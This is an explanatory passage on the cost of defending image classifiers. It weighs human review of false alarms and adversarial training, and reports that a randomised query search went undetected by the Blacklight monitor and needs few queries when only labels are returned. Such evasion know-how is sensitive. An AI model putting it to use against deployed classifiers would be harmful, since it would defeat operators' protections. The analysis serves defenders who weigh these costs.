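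Human review probably costs more than the automatic checks. Suppose the filter wrongly flags 1% of 150,000 daily uploads, and a reviewer paid $20 an hour spends 30 seconds on each. That makes 1,500 false alarms and 12.5 hours of work a day, or about $7,500 a month, twice the price of the automatic checks. These figures are illustrative, but a defence that costs little to train may still be expensive to run. Adversarial training, for example, lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures. If that raised the false-alarm rate from 1% to 2%, the extra reviewing would cost far more than the training.

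An operator can also watch for searches by looking for many similar queries. Blacklight, a published system, does this by comparing fingerprints of recent queries. Liu and colleagues report that it never detected a randomised version of their search, so an operator could pay to run such a monitor and still miss some attackers.

Hiding the scores and returning only labels costs an operator almost nothing. Attackers using HopSkipJump or RayS then needed hundreds or thousands of queries for a typical picture. Liu and colleagues' search needs a median of only 39 queries on ResNet-50, compared with 11 for Square Attack, which uses the scores, so hiding them now gives much less protection than it used to.
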